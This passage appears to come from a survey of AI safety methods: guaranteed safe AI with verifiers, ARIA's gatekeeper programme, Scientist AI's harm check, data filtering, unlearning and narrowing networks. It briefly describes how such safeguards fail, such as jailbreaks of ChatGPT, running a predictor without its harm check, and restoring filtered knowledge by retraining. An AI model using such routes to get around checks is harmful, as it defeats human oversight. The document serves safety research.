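The Collatz problem is whether a particular program stops for every starting whole number. The program halves the number if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. Mathematicians have failed to solve this problem for decades. A programmer who uses only loops with a fixed number of rounds avoids such problems, because all of those programs stop. Nothing in gradient descent prevents it from producing calculations this hard to analyse, so a network with 175 billion weights may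 contain many of them.

The example also shows that inspection can answer a narrow enough question about a program even when the general question remains open. Mathematicians have checked every starting number up to 2⁷¹, so we know the program stops for any starting number that fits in 64 bits.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) compares AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. By contrast, OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. Some direct evidence also comes from software. HACMS, a DARPA programme, put components with machine-checked proofs into real vehicles, including a manned helicopter (Ammann, *Safeguarded AI*, 2026). The components, which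 included the operating-system kernel seL4, withstood sustained attack by testers.

One objection is that people already knew how to write an operating-system kernel, whereas nobody knows how to write a program by hand that converses as well as a language model. Cyc is a discouraging precedent. Proofs have also become much more laborious as systems have grown, and attackers have broken into verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware, which the proofs did not cover.

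Another objection is that a readable method can produce an unreadable result, as when a short training program produces a language model. For this reason, *Glass box learners want to be black box* questions the hope that a clearly written algorithm for intelligence would be safe.

Even if a system's goals and its way of making decisions are readable, false knowledge of the world could defeat a good goal. A controller with the readable goal of keeping the pavement dry would run the sprinkler all day if its unreadable world model implied that sprinklers dry pavements. Some people still reply that a system's knowledge can stay opaque as long as its goals and decision-making are readable. Present language models don't keep their knowledge separate from the rest in this way.

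### Inductive logic programming

Inductive logic programming is a machine learning method that produces a set of logical rules. The user supplies background facts, examples that the rules should cover and examples that they shouldn't. Given family records and a few pairs of grandparents and grandchildren, it can learn that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of Y and Y is a parent of Z. It compares well with neural networks on several properties that matter for safety.

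| Property | Inductive logic programming | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Stating a requirement | Add it to the background knowledge as a logical rule | Usually a penalty in training, which the network can still violate |
| Small changes to the data | Renaming things or repeating examples has no effect, but one wrong label can change every rule | Often little effect, but deliberately chosen changes to an input can fool the network |
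| Control over assumptions | The user sets the vocabulary, the shape of the rules and their maximum length | The user sets the architecture, but the preferences of the training method are poorly understood |
| Editing | Add or delete a rule | Train further, with little control over what else changes |
| Reading | Each rule is readable, though long programs are hard to follow | Mostly post-hoc explanations |

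To check a requirement, a program adds the negation of the requirement to the learned rules and looks for a contradiction. If it finds one, the rules guarantee the requirement. This can take impractically long in the worst case, as it can for neural networks, but it is often easy for rules in a restricted logic such as Datalog, where every query finishes. Richer logics allow rules that build ever larger expressions, and such rules can encode any program, so writing a model as rules limits its capabilities only if the logic is restricted.

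The advantages apply only where the data already consist of named things and relations. Rules can't easily take pixels as input, and a requirement like "respect human values" is hard to write in logic. Methods that tolerate errors in the data may break a requirement that the user gave only through examples. A user who restricts the rules heavily may end up writing most of the solution themselves.

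Inductive logic programming is far behind neural networks on almost every task, including some in chemistry where it once did well. This may be partly because fewer people have worked on it. Around 2020, it had about 130 researchers worldwide, compared with more than 400 at a single deep-learning laboratory. Combining it with neural networks lets it handle more tasks but tends to lose the properties in the table. Inductive logic programming may be more useful for writing requirements. It could learn readable rules from examples of safe and unsafe behaviour, and people could correct the rules before applying them to another system.

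### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues use the term "guaranteed safe AI" for systems with three components:

- A world model describes how the system's actions affect the world.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

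The sprinkler network can serve as a small world model. Suppose a neural network decides when to water a garden, and the specification allows it to raise the chance of a slippery pavement by at most 5 percentage points, averaged over the year. A simple program between the neural network and the valve lets the sprinkler run on at most one summer day in six and never in winter. On a summer day without rain, the sprinkler raises the chance from 5% to 63.5%, or by 58.5 points. The rise is smaller on a rainy day. One summer day in six is one day in twelve over the year, so the average rise is at most 58.5 / 12, or 4.9 points.

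This proof holds for any neural network because it doesn't depend on the weights. Guaranteed safe AI restricts a system's actions but lets the system stay large and unreadable. Only the parts around it need to be in a form that people or programs can check.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide. Their scale for world models starts with no model, followed by a black-box simulator. Higher levels include causal models that experts have fully audited and models proven to agree with the laws of physics. Verifiers range from improvised tests to proofs short enough for a person to follow. For strong guarantees, they want at least a verifier that can calculate how much of the system's possible behaviour it has not yet covered.

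Writing the specification may be the hardest part. A chatbot that must never give harmful advice needs a definition of harm, and a system that optimises hard to satisfy an approximate definition may find the cases where the definition fails. Narrower specifications are more practical. One of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples is a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on a programme called Safeguarded AI. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs. In late 2025 ARIA cancelled the part that would have developed specialised AI systems for this. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's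 *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models were improving faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the cancelled part to tools for writing and checking proofs.

Ammann, the current director, now considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the plan also relied on the possibility that AI with dangerous uses would not become openly available, but it has. ARIA is now providing £22 million for eight projects to test whether AI can help prove that real software and hardware are secure. Their aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The programme ends in late 2027, and most of its effort now goes into making other systems hard to attack rather than confining the most capable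 AI.

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed Scientist AI, a system that would make predictions without having goals. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, founded the non-profit organisation LawZero in Montreal to build it. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe the design:

1. Label the data. A web page that says vaccines are harmful enters the training data as "this author wrote that vaccines are harmful". The system then has to explain why people write such things, and whether the claim is true is a separate question.
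2. Train a predictor to estimate the probability that a statement is true, given the data. Training never rewards an answer for its effects on the world. If two futures are equally likely beforehand, swapping them must not change how training scores the predictor.
3. Check each answer before releasing it. A separate program uses the predictor to estimate how much the answer would raise the log-odds of a specified harm, and withholds the answer if the rise reaches a threshold.

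Using log-odds makes the check stricter for rare harms. An answer that raises the chance of a disaster from 0.1% to 0.2% adds 0.69 to the log-odds, so a threshold of 0.5 blocks it. An answer that raises the chance of another harm from 10% to 11% adds only 0.11 and passes, although the increase in probability is ten times as large.

Scientist AI doesn't restrict the form of the model in the way that an additive score does. The predictor is a large neural network, which could in principle represent an agent with goals. Bengio and colleagues argue instead that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would raise the odds of harm too much even with the check in place. Their main theorem is:

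chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Bengio and colleagues group untrained predictors by their training error and define R as the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the most that training can multiply this share within a group. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance that a trained predictor is dangerous is at most one in a million. The theorem follows almost directly from these definitions, so the argument depends on whether R and C are small. They acknowledge that nobody can compute either in practice.

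Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. In their example, the predictor checks a mental-health chatbot, and harming 100 users takes 100 wrong safety judgements per user. If 1% of predictors make any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and they offer the figure only to give a sense of scale. But the figure could be far too low, because mistakes in a neural network often have a common cause. If one error about which remarks are harmless led to all 10,000 mistakes, the share could be close to 1%.

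The argument for C is more persuasive. Reinforcement learning can reward a system for achieving its goals, whereas this training method has no signal that favours harmful outcomes. The share of dangerous predictors could increase only if danger happened to be linked to accuracy.

So far Scientist AI is mostly a design. Bengio and colleagues list requirements for the labelling step but give no complete algorithm, and they leave tests of their assumptions to future work. LawZero describes the approach as two changes to the usual way of training large models, one in how it labels data and one in the later stages of training. It plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, and they will first be used to block harmful actions by other AI systems. LawZero has CAN$300 million from the Canadian and German governments, as The Korea Times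 reported in *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

### Cognitive emulation and small deployed models

In 2023, Conjecture, a London AI company, proposed cognitive emulation, which means building AI systems out of steps that resemble human reasoning. Such a system would be good at chess for the same reasons as a human player, so people could predict its limits from their knowledge of human limits. Developers would keep the parts that people can't interpret as few and as small as possible. The proposal included little technical detail and no mathematical guarantee that a system made of limited steps is itself limited.

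*Limits to legibility* points to a difficulty with copying human reasoning in readable steps. The Go program AlphaGo combines a search, which it could present as a list of board positions, with a neural network that judges how promising each position is. Those judgements are the most important part of the program, and they are hard to explain. People also reason partly in steps they can describe and partly by intuition, so a system that reasons like a person may need a large unreadable part too.

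A simpler proposal is to have a large neural network write a small readable model and deploy only the small one. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest replacing neural networks, or important parts of them, with ordinary code that an AI writes and a program can verify. VIPER's decision trees show that this can work for narrow tasks. A bank could have a language model draft an additive credit score, check every curve itself, and run the score on a computer with no connection to the language model. The score can only return a number, whatever an applicant enters. This proposal uses limits on a model's form more directly than the others here.

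### If the structured model is wrong

A proof about a world model applies to the real world only if the model is accurate. Suppose algae make a wet pavement slippery 95% of the time instead of the 70% in the model. The watering schedule can then raise the average chance of a slippery pavement by 6.8 points, which exceeds the 5-point limit even though the proof contains no error.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a guarantee can allow for errors in the model. If the model has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong at each step, a plan proved safe stays safe for 1,000 steps with a probability of at least 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. Raising this to 99.9% requires a chance of error of about one in a million per step, which is a demanding standard for a model of an economy or a hospital.

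Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system that could carry out complicated, dangerous plans would itself need an accurate world model, so accurate models must be possible. But this doesn't show that people could read such a model, and they doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both readable and highly accurate. They suggest instead proving that a system is safe for every behaviour within a range. For example, a proof about a self-driving car could cover anything a pedestrian might do at up to 6 metres per second, though the car would then often brake unnecessarily.

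Monitoring can catch some errors after deployment, and Ammann includes it in the plans for ARIA's tools. If the pavement were slippery on 19 of the first 20 wet days, the gardener would have good reason to doubt the 70% figure, because a result that extreme would have less than a 1% chance of occurring if the figure were correct. Monitoring works for hazards that cause many small accidents, but not for a disaster that happens once.

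Scientist AI has a similar weakness. Bengio and colleagues measure danger by the best prediction that the available data allow, not by what would really happen, so even an ideal predictor could miss a hazard that the data don't reveal. To guard against this, they propose a predictor that is uncertain when evidence is thin, and a check that withholds an answer when even one plausible reading of the evidence implies danger. Cognitive emulation would probably copy human errors along with human reasoning. The main protection for a small deployed model is someone reading it and noticing its mistakes. This worked when experts read a pneumonia model, but not when people used a model to price an apartment with three bathrooms.

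### Whether restricted systems can compete

On noisy tables, a readable model may lose almost no accuracy, so a bank gives up little by deploying only an additive score. For language, nobody has built a readable model that comes close to a large neural network. Deploying only a small model is therefore practical for narrow tasks, while inductive logic programming and cognitive emulation face the greatest difficulty as general replacements for large networks.

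Guaranteed safe AI and Scientist AI avoid much of this problem by keeping a large network inside the system. They have other drawbacks, such as the work of proving things and the loss of useful actions that a cautious check blocks. ARIA is counting on AI to make proofs much easier to produce. If it does, the capabilities that make AI dangerous will also make it easier to check.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that Scientist AI involves no trade-off between accuracy and safety, because the honesty that makes its predictions accurate also makes deception unlikely. This argument concerns one training method, and it doesn't show that the method's predictions will be as good as those of the best ordinary models. Bengio and colleagues say that depends on separate assumptions.

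People could also agree to use a safer method that works less well, as they do when they require expensive tests for aircraft. But the agreement would have to hold between competing companies and countries. ARIA tried to build one around gatekeepers but gave up within two years.

### What happens to the large network

The language model that drafted the bank's credit score can still write malware, even though the score itself can't. Restricting the deployed model therefore protects against people who can reach only that model, but not against employees, thieves or anyone else with access to the language model. Deleting the language model would help only if nobody else had a similar one, and ARIA's experience suggests that somebody else will have one.

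A large network might also put faults into what it writes, whether by mistake or because training gave it the wrong goals. Formal proofs offer good protection against this. Finding a proof can be very hard, but a program of a few hundred lines can check one, so people can use proofs from a system they don't trust. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest training the system that writes proofs only on mathematics and computer science, and giving it no way to act except by adding theorems to a library.

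A proof checker can't detect that the world model leaves out the algae or that the specification leaves out a kind of harm. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the assumptions in the world model and specification, which people have to audit. How much AI can help with the whole process depends on how reliable and well aligned it is, and she lists this as an open question. Cognitive emulation has the same problem inside the deployed system if any of its steps use a language model, because the language model keeps abilities that the other steps don't need.

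Scientist AI's end product is the large network itself. A predictor that can accurately estimate whether a plan would cause harm can also help someone find the most harmful plan. Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse and the safety of agents built around the predictor from their safety argument. The harm check would block many requests for harmful plans, but it is a separate program, so anyone with a copy of the predictor's weights could run the predictor without it.

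## Limiting capabilities with smaller or narrower networks

A language model's structure rules out very few abilities. A developer can still try to produce a network that lacks a dangerous ability by making the network smaller, leaving some subjects out of its training data, or removing skills it has already learned. None of these methods comes with a proof that the ability is absent, so researchers measure how badly the network does at the unwanted task, how well it does at everything else, and how much further training it takes to bring the ability back.

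### Why small networks can do less

Size limits how much a network can store. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) measured about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when training repeats each fact 1,000 times. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits, which by the paper's estimate is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain. A model with 100 million parameters can store only 200 million bits, so most of that material wouldn't fit.

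Small networks mostly lack the rarer skills. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) describes training as a series of stages, in which the parameters useful for common skills change much faster than those useful for rare ones. If time, data or parameters run out, the network doesn't learn the rare skills. In the mathematical model of *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024), a network learns an advanced skill only after learning all its prerequisites, so one missing basic skill can block several advanced ones.

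A network's size limits the total amount it can learn, but not any particular skill, dangerous or otherwise. A small network is bad at virology for the same reasons that it is bad at obscure history, and a developer can make it good at one rare subject by making that subject common in the training data.

### Why size is an unstable limit

Networks of a given size have also quickly become more capable. The table uses data that the research group Epoch AI collected up to August 2025. The scores are from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four possible answers each.

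| Model | Released | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 1.8 trillion | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 8 billion | 26% |
| o1 | December 2024 | not listed | 75% |
| DeepSeek R1 (Qwen3 8B) | May 2025 | 8 billion | 61% |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | July 2025 | 32 billion | 74% |

EXAONE, which is small enough to run on a single gaming graphics card, nearly matched OpenAI's o1 seven months later. Epoch AI concluded that anyone with such a card, costing under $2,500, could run models as good as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. It cautions that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks.

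*Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) found that open models' capability per parameter doubled about every three months. At that rate, a model could match GPT-4 after two years with 1/256 of its parameters, or about 7 billion. The 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model came out 23 months after GPT-4 and scored about twice as high. A limit of 10 billion parameters would therefore have excluded GPT-4's abilities in 2023 but not in 2025.

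Three changes drive the trend:

- Better data. *Physics of Language Models* notes that much of the internet contains little worth knowing, so richer text makes better use of the same parameters.
- Distillation. Qwen2.5 32B scored 47% on the science questions. A Qwen model of the same size that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its much larger R1 scored 62%.
- More computation at run time. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 57.5%, and a version trained to reason at length before answering scored 68.9% with the same 15 billion parameters.

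These overlap, since the distilled Qwen model also reasons at length. Developers will probably continue to have strong models whose outputs they can use to train small ones. According to more recent figures from Epoch AI, the best models with downloadable weights have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. That average covers open models of every size, so it doesn't update the estimate for models that run on a single graphics card.

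### Filtering the training data

Filtering is more selective than shrinking the network. The developer removes text about a dangerous subject before training starts, so that the network never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this on knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens of text. Their full filter has two stages:

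1. A program counts the words in each document that appear on a list of technical terms. Documents with fewer than two stay in. About 92% of documents pass at this point, which keeps the process cheap.
2. A small classifier, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, reads the remaining documents and removes those it rates as too dangerous.

Their strictest version skips the second stage and removes every document with two or more listed terms, about 8% of the main training data. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

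O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions whose answers are harmless but related to biological threats. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models scored no better than chance on that version, and showed no overall loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

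Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic measured a much smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). They removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data, and accuracy on harmful questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing scores 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Performance on general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly. The classifier that did best on artificial test documents was a poor filter for real ones. When Chen and colleagues added it as a second check, the model's harmful knowledge rose slightly.

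### Filtering words instead of documents

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed only the tokens about medicine from their models' training data. If an article about growing vegetables in water mentions in passing that this prevents food poisoning, a document filter has to keep or discard the whole article, while a token filter can remove just the mention. Medicine was a stand-in for a dangerous subject, because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters.

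They calculated that an ordinary model could predict medical text as well as the largest document-filtered model with about 1/30 of the training computation, and as well as the largest token-filtered model with less than 1/7,000. In the kind of training they used, computation grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters. Token filtering therefore made a model with 1.8 billion parameters about as good at medicine as an ordinary one with 21 million, though it still performed like a 1.8-billion-parameter model for most other purposes.

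The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. One of them, when asked about bone cysts, answered that they are a type of bacteria. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology, the subject closest to medicine, but not in other sciences or the humanities.

A model can learn to refuse questions about a subject it knows little about. After training to refuse medical questions, the token-filtered model refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The document-filtered model, however, refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered model only has to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. It was poor at telling one medical field from another, so token filtering wouldn't work for a developer who wants different refusal rules for each field.

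Filtering was found to work better on larger models when each was compared with an unfiltered model of the same size. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) also saw the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widen with size, in models of up to 5 billion parameters, but they point out that larger filtered models were still better at the removed subjects than smaller ones. A filtered model could therefore become dangerous as it grows, even while it falls further behind an unfiltered model of the same size.

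### When the labels are wrong

Filters miss some dangerous text and flag some harmless text. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Data Filtering* that O'Brien and colleagues' classifier catches 98% of the dangerous documents, but that only 44% of the documents it flags are dangerous. Larger models learn more from each example, so the 2% of dangerous documents that the classifier misses may matter more as models grow.

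Shilov and colleagues' alternative is to let the network learn the subject in a part that they can delete:

1. Reserve some of the network's neurons and attention heads for the unwanted subject.
2. When a passage is labelled as unwanted, update only the reserved parts.
3. When a passage is labelled as safe, switch the reserved parts off, so that the rest of the network learns to work without them.
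4. When the label is uncertain, update everything. By this time the reserved parts respond most strongly to the unwanted subject, so they absorb most of what an unlabelled passage on it teaches.
5. After training, set the reserved parts to zero.

They used this to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. At any given level of performance on general knowledge, the model did worse on biology than one trained on filtered data, although general training became 6% slower. They then measured how much biology text the model had to be trained on to match one trained on unfiltered data.

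| Method | Tokens needed to restore biology |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training | 13 million |
| Filtering biology articles only | 85 million |
| Filtering biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 92 million |
| Deleting the reserved parts | 92 million |

The method's advantage over strict filtering is therefore in tolerating bad labels and keeping useful knowledge, not in durability.

Roland and colleagues extended the idea to several removable modules in one network. Their 800-million-parameter model had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code. One training run gave nearly the same results as five separately filtered models. With half of the labels missing, deleting a module removed more of the model's knowledge of that subject than filtering did. A developer could give only a vetted laboratory access to the virology module, but the developer's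 own copy would still contain all the modules. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, has not used the method in its production models and is not sure it ever will.

Current practice is often less ambitious. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for duplicates, personal data and sexual content, but leaves detecting specific harms to future work. Developers of biological models have gone further. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the training data for Evo 2, a DNA model, exclude viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes. Further training on those viruses can improve some of the abilities that the filter was meant to prevent. It is also unclear whether the results from language models apply to biological models.

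### How durable filtering is

O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the missing knowledge by training their filtered models on about 300 million tokens of text on the subject. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this text as models whose safeguards were added after their original training. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, scrambles a network's internal response to dangerous topics. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text was enough to undo circuit breaking, but it did not change the filtered models.

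This is modest protection in absolute terms, because 300 million tokens is about 0.05% of the original training text. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone able to do a little retraining could usually do more. They think getting good data would be harder, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, but nobody knows how good the data would have to be.

### What filtering cannot prevent

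A model can use information it never learned if someone supplies it at run time. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers, designed to be hard for a non-expert without the summary and trivial with it. Models trained on filtered data did well once the summary was in the prompt, and a search tool could supply the same text. Circuit breaking prevented models from using the supplied text, so it complements data filtering. But no combination the researchers tested held up when they retrained the model and also gave it the text.

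Filtering doesn't remove the general skill of reading and reasoning, so a model may still be able to explain a paper to a novice or work out the steps that the paper leaves out. One defense of filtering is that if the information is easy to find, a person could find it without the model's help. That is true for looking up a fact, but it is less reassuring when the person also needs help understanding the paper.

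Models may also learn a subject from text that looks harmless. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 learned some basic French even though OpenAI trained it on English documents, a few of which quoted a little French. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether unsafe abilities can arise in practice from data that has passed a filter.

Filtering also seems to work less well against bad behaviour than against knowledge. When other researchers trained models on data without toxic text, some were easier to provoke into harmful answers than unfiltered models. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies, which need no precise knowledge. If so, filtering is better suited to limiting knowledge of virology than to limiting persuasion or deception,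 which appear in novels, news reports and ordinary conversation.

### Suppressing an ability, then distilling

Filtering requires a new training run and labels for the whole dataset. Unlearning takes less work, because the developer trains a finished model a little more to do badly at the unwanted task. But a few steps of further training usually bring the ability back.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one network with 100 million parameters on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual network to copy the English-only one until their outputs were almost identical, on Korean text as well as English. When they taught both networks Korean, the bilingual one learned it much faster, evidently because its weights still held knowledge of Korean that no longer appeared in its outputs. A network that started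 from random weights and copied the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only network.

This suggests a two-step method in which the developer suppresses the ability with ordinary unlearning, then distils the suppressed model into a newly initialised network. Unlike distillation into trees, this produces another neural network. The student learns only from the teacher's outputs, so it doesn't acquire knowledge that those outputs don't reveal.

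The method depends on how well the first step, unlearning, works. In an arithmetic test, the aim was to keep addition and subtraction and remove multiplication and division. The best unlearning method left 80% accuracy on the wanted problems and 1.3% on the unwanted ones. Another left 62% and 6.8%, and its student was less resistant to relearning.

Training a fresh network costs a lot, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the suppressed network and repairing it by distillation:

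starting weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + α × β × random noise

β sets the strength of the noise. With α at 0 nothing changes, and with α at 1 only noise remains. Higher values made the ability harder to restore but required more repair. At the strongest setting, the result was as durable as retraining on perfectly filtered data, with 60–80% of the computation and labels for only 0.01% of the data.

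The method has shown a clear advantage only in small, artificial tests. Lee and colleagues also applied it to a real model, Google's Gemma-2-2B, with α at 0.25, to remove knowledge related to biological and cyber weapons. Relearning became slower, but scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, were 4.88% lower on average, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they did too little repair, since they used only 0.015% as much text as Google had used to train the model.

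Many companies already distil their large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and suppressing an ability first would add little to the cost. But the small model lacks only the abilities that were suppressed in the large one. If someone distils the original model instead, the small one can acquire the dangerous ability too.

### Cutting a network down to one skill

A developer might keep one of a model's abilities and remove all the others, instead of removing just one. A programming assistant, for example, doesn't need knowledge of Roman history or virology. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) examines two obstacles to narrowing a model in this way.

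One obstacle is that a network may have to learn broad skills before it can learn a narrow one. Michaud and colleagues used the odd-number rule that additive models fail on, where the answer is "yes" if an odd number of the inputs are "yes". Four easy tasks each applied the rule to a different group of four inputs, and a hard task applied it to all 16. They trained 40 networks on the hard task alone, and none had learned it after 2 billion examples. When they trained 40 networks on the easy tasks as well, 27 learned the hard one, typically within 200 million examples. Once a network can solve the easy tasks, it can solve the hard one by checking whether an odd number of the four answers are "yes".

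Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived, and point out that a self-driving car doesn't need to train on a broad collection of text. But where skills do build on one another in this way, training only on the narrow task may fail, and training broadly leaves the developer with extra skills to remove. This dependence also makes filtering harder, because the prerequisites of a dangerous skill in biology include ordinary biology, which most users want the model to keep.

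The other obstacle is that different skills share neurons. Michaud and colleagues trained a network on two separate families of these tasks, then deleted the neurons that mattered least to one family, stopping before that family's performance became unrecoverable. A little retraining often still brought back part of the other family. How much the two overlapped depended heavily on the random starting weights. When they first trained the network further on the wanted tasks, with a penalty that pushes whole neurons towards zero, they couldn't recover the unwanted tasks however many or few neurons they then deleted.

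They also cut down Llama-3.2-1B, a general language model with about a billion parameters, to predict Python code. They removed up to 80% of the neurons in one type of layer and regained the lost performance with some further training on Python. For a given size and amount of data, the cut-down networks predicted code better than small networks trained from scratch or by distillation. After retraining, however, deleting neurons at random worked about as well as deleting those that seemed least important for Python. The model apparently has no separate set of Python neurons, or at least none that this procedure could find.

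Michaud and colleagues tested the cut-down language models only on Python, so they don't know which other skills survived. The experiment is good evidence that a narrow network can run with less compute, but no evidence that it is safer.

A large network's general ability may come from many separate circuits or from one unified method of reasoning. If the circuits are separate, it should be possible to move one skill into a small network without the others. The nine-connection circuit for closing quotation marks suggests that some simple skills are separate, at least in networks trained to have few connections. A skill such as planning an experiment may depend on much more of the network, in which case a narrow network that was good at it would also have most of the general abilities.
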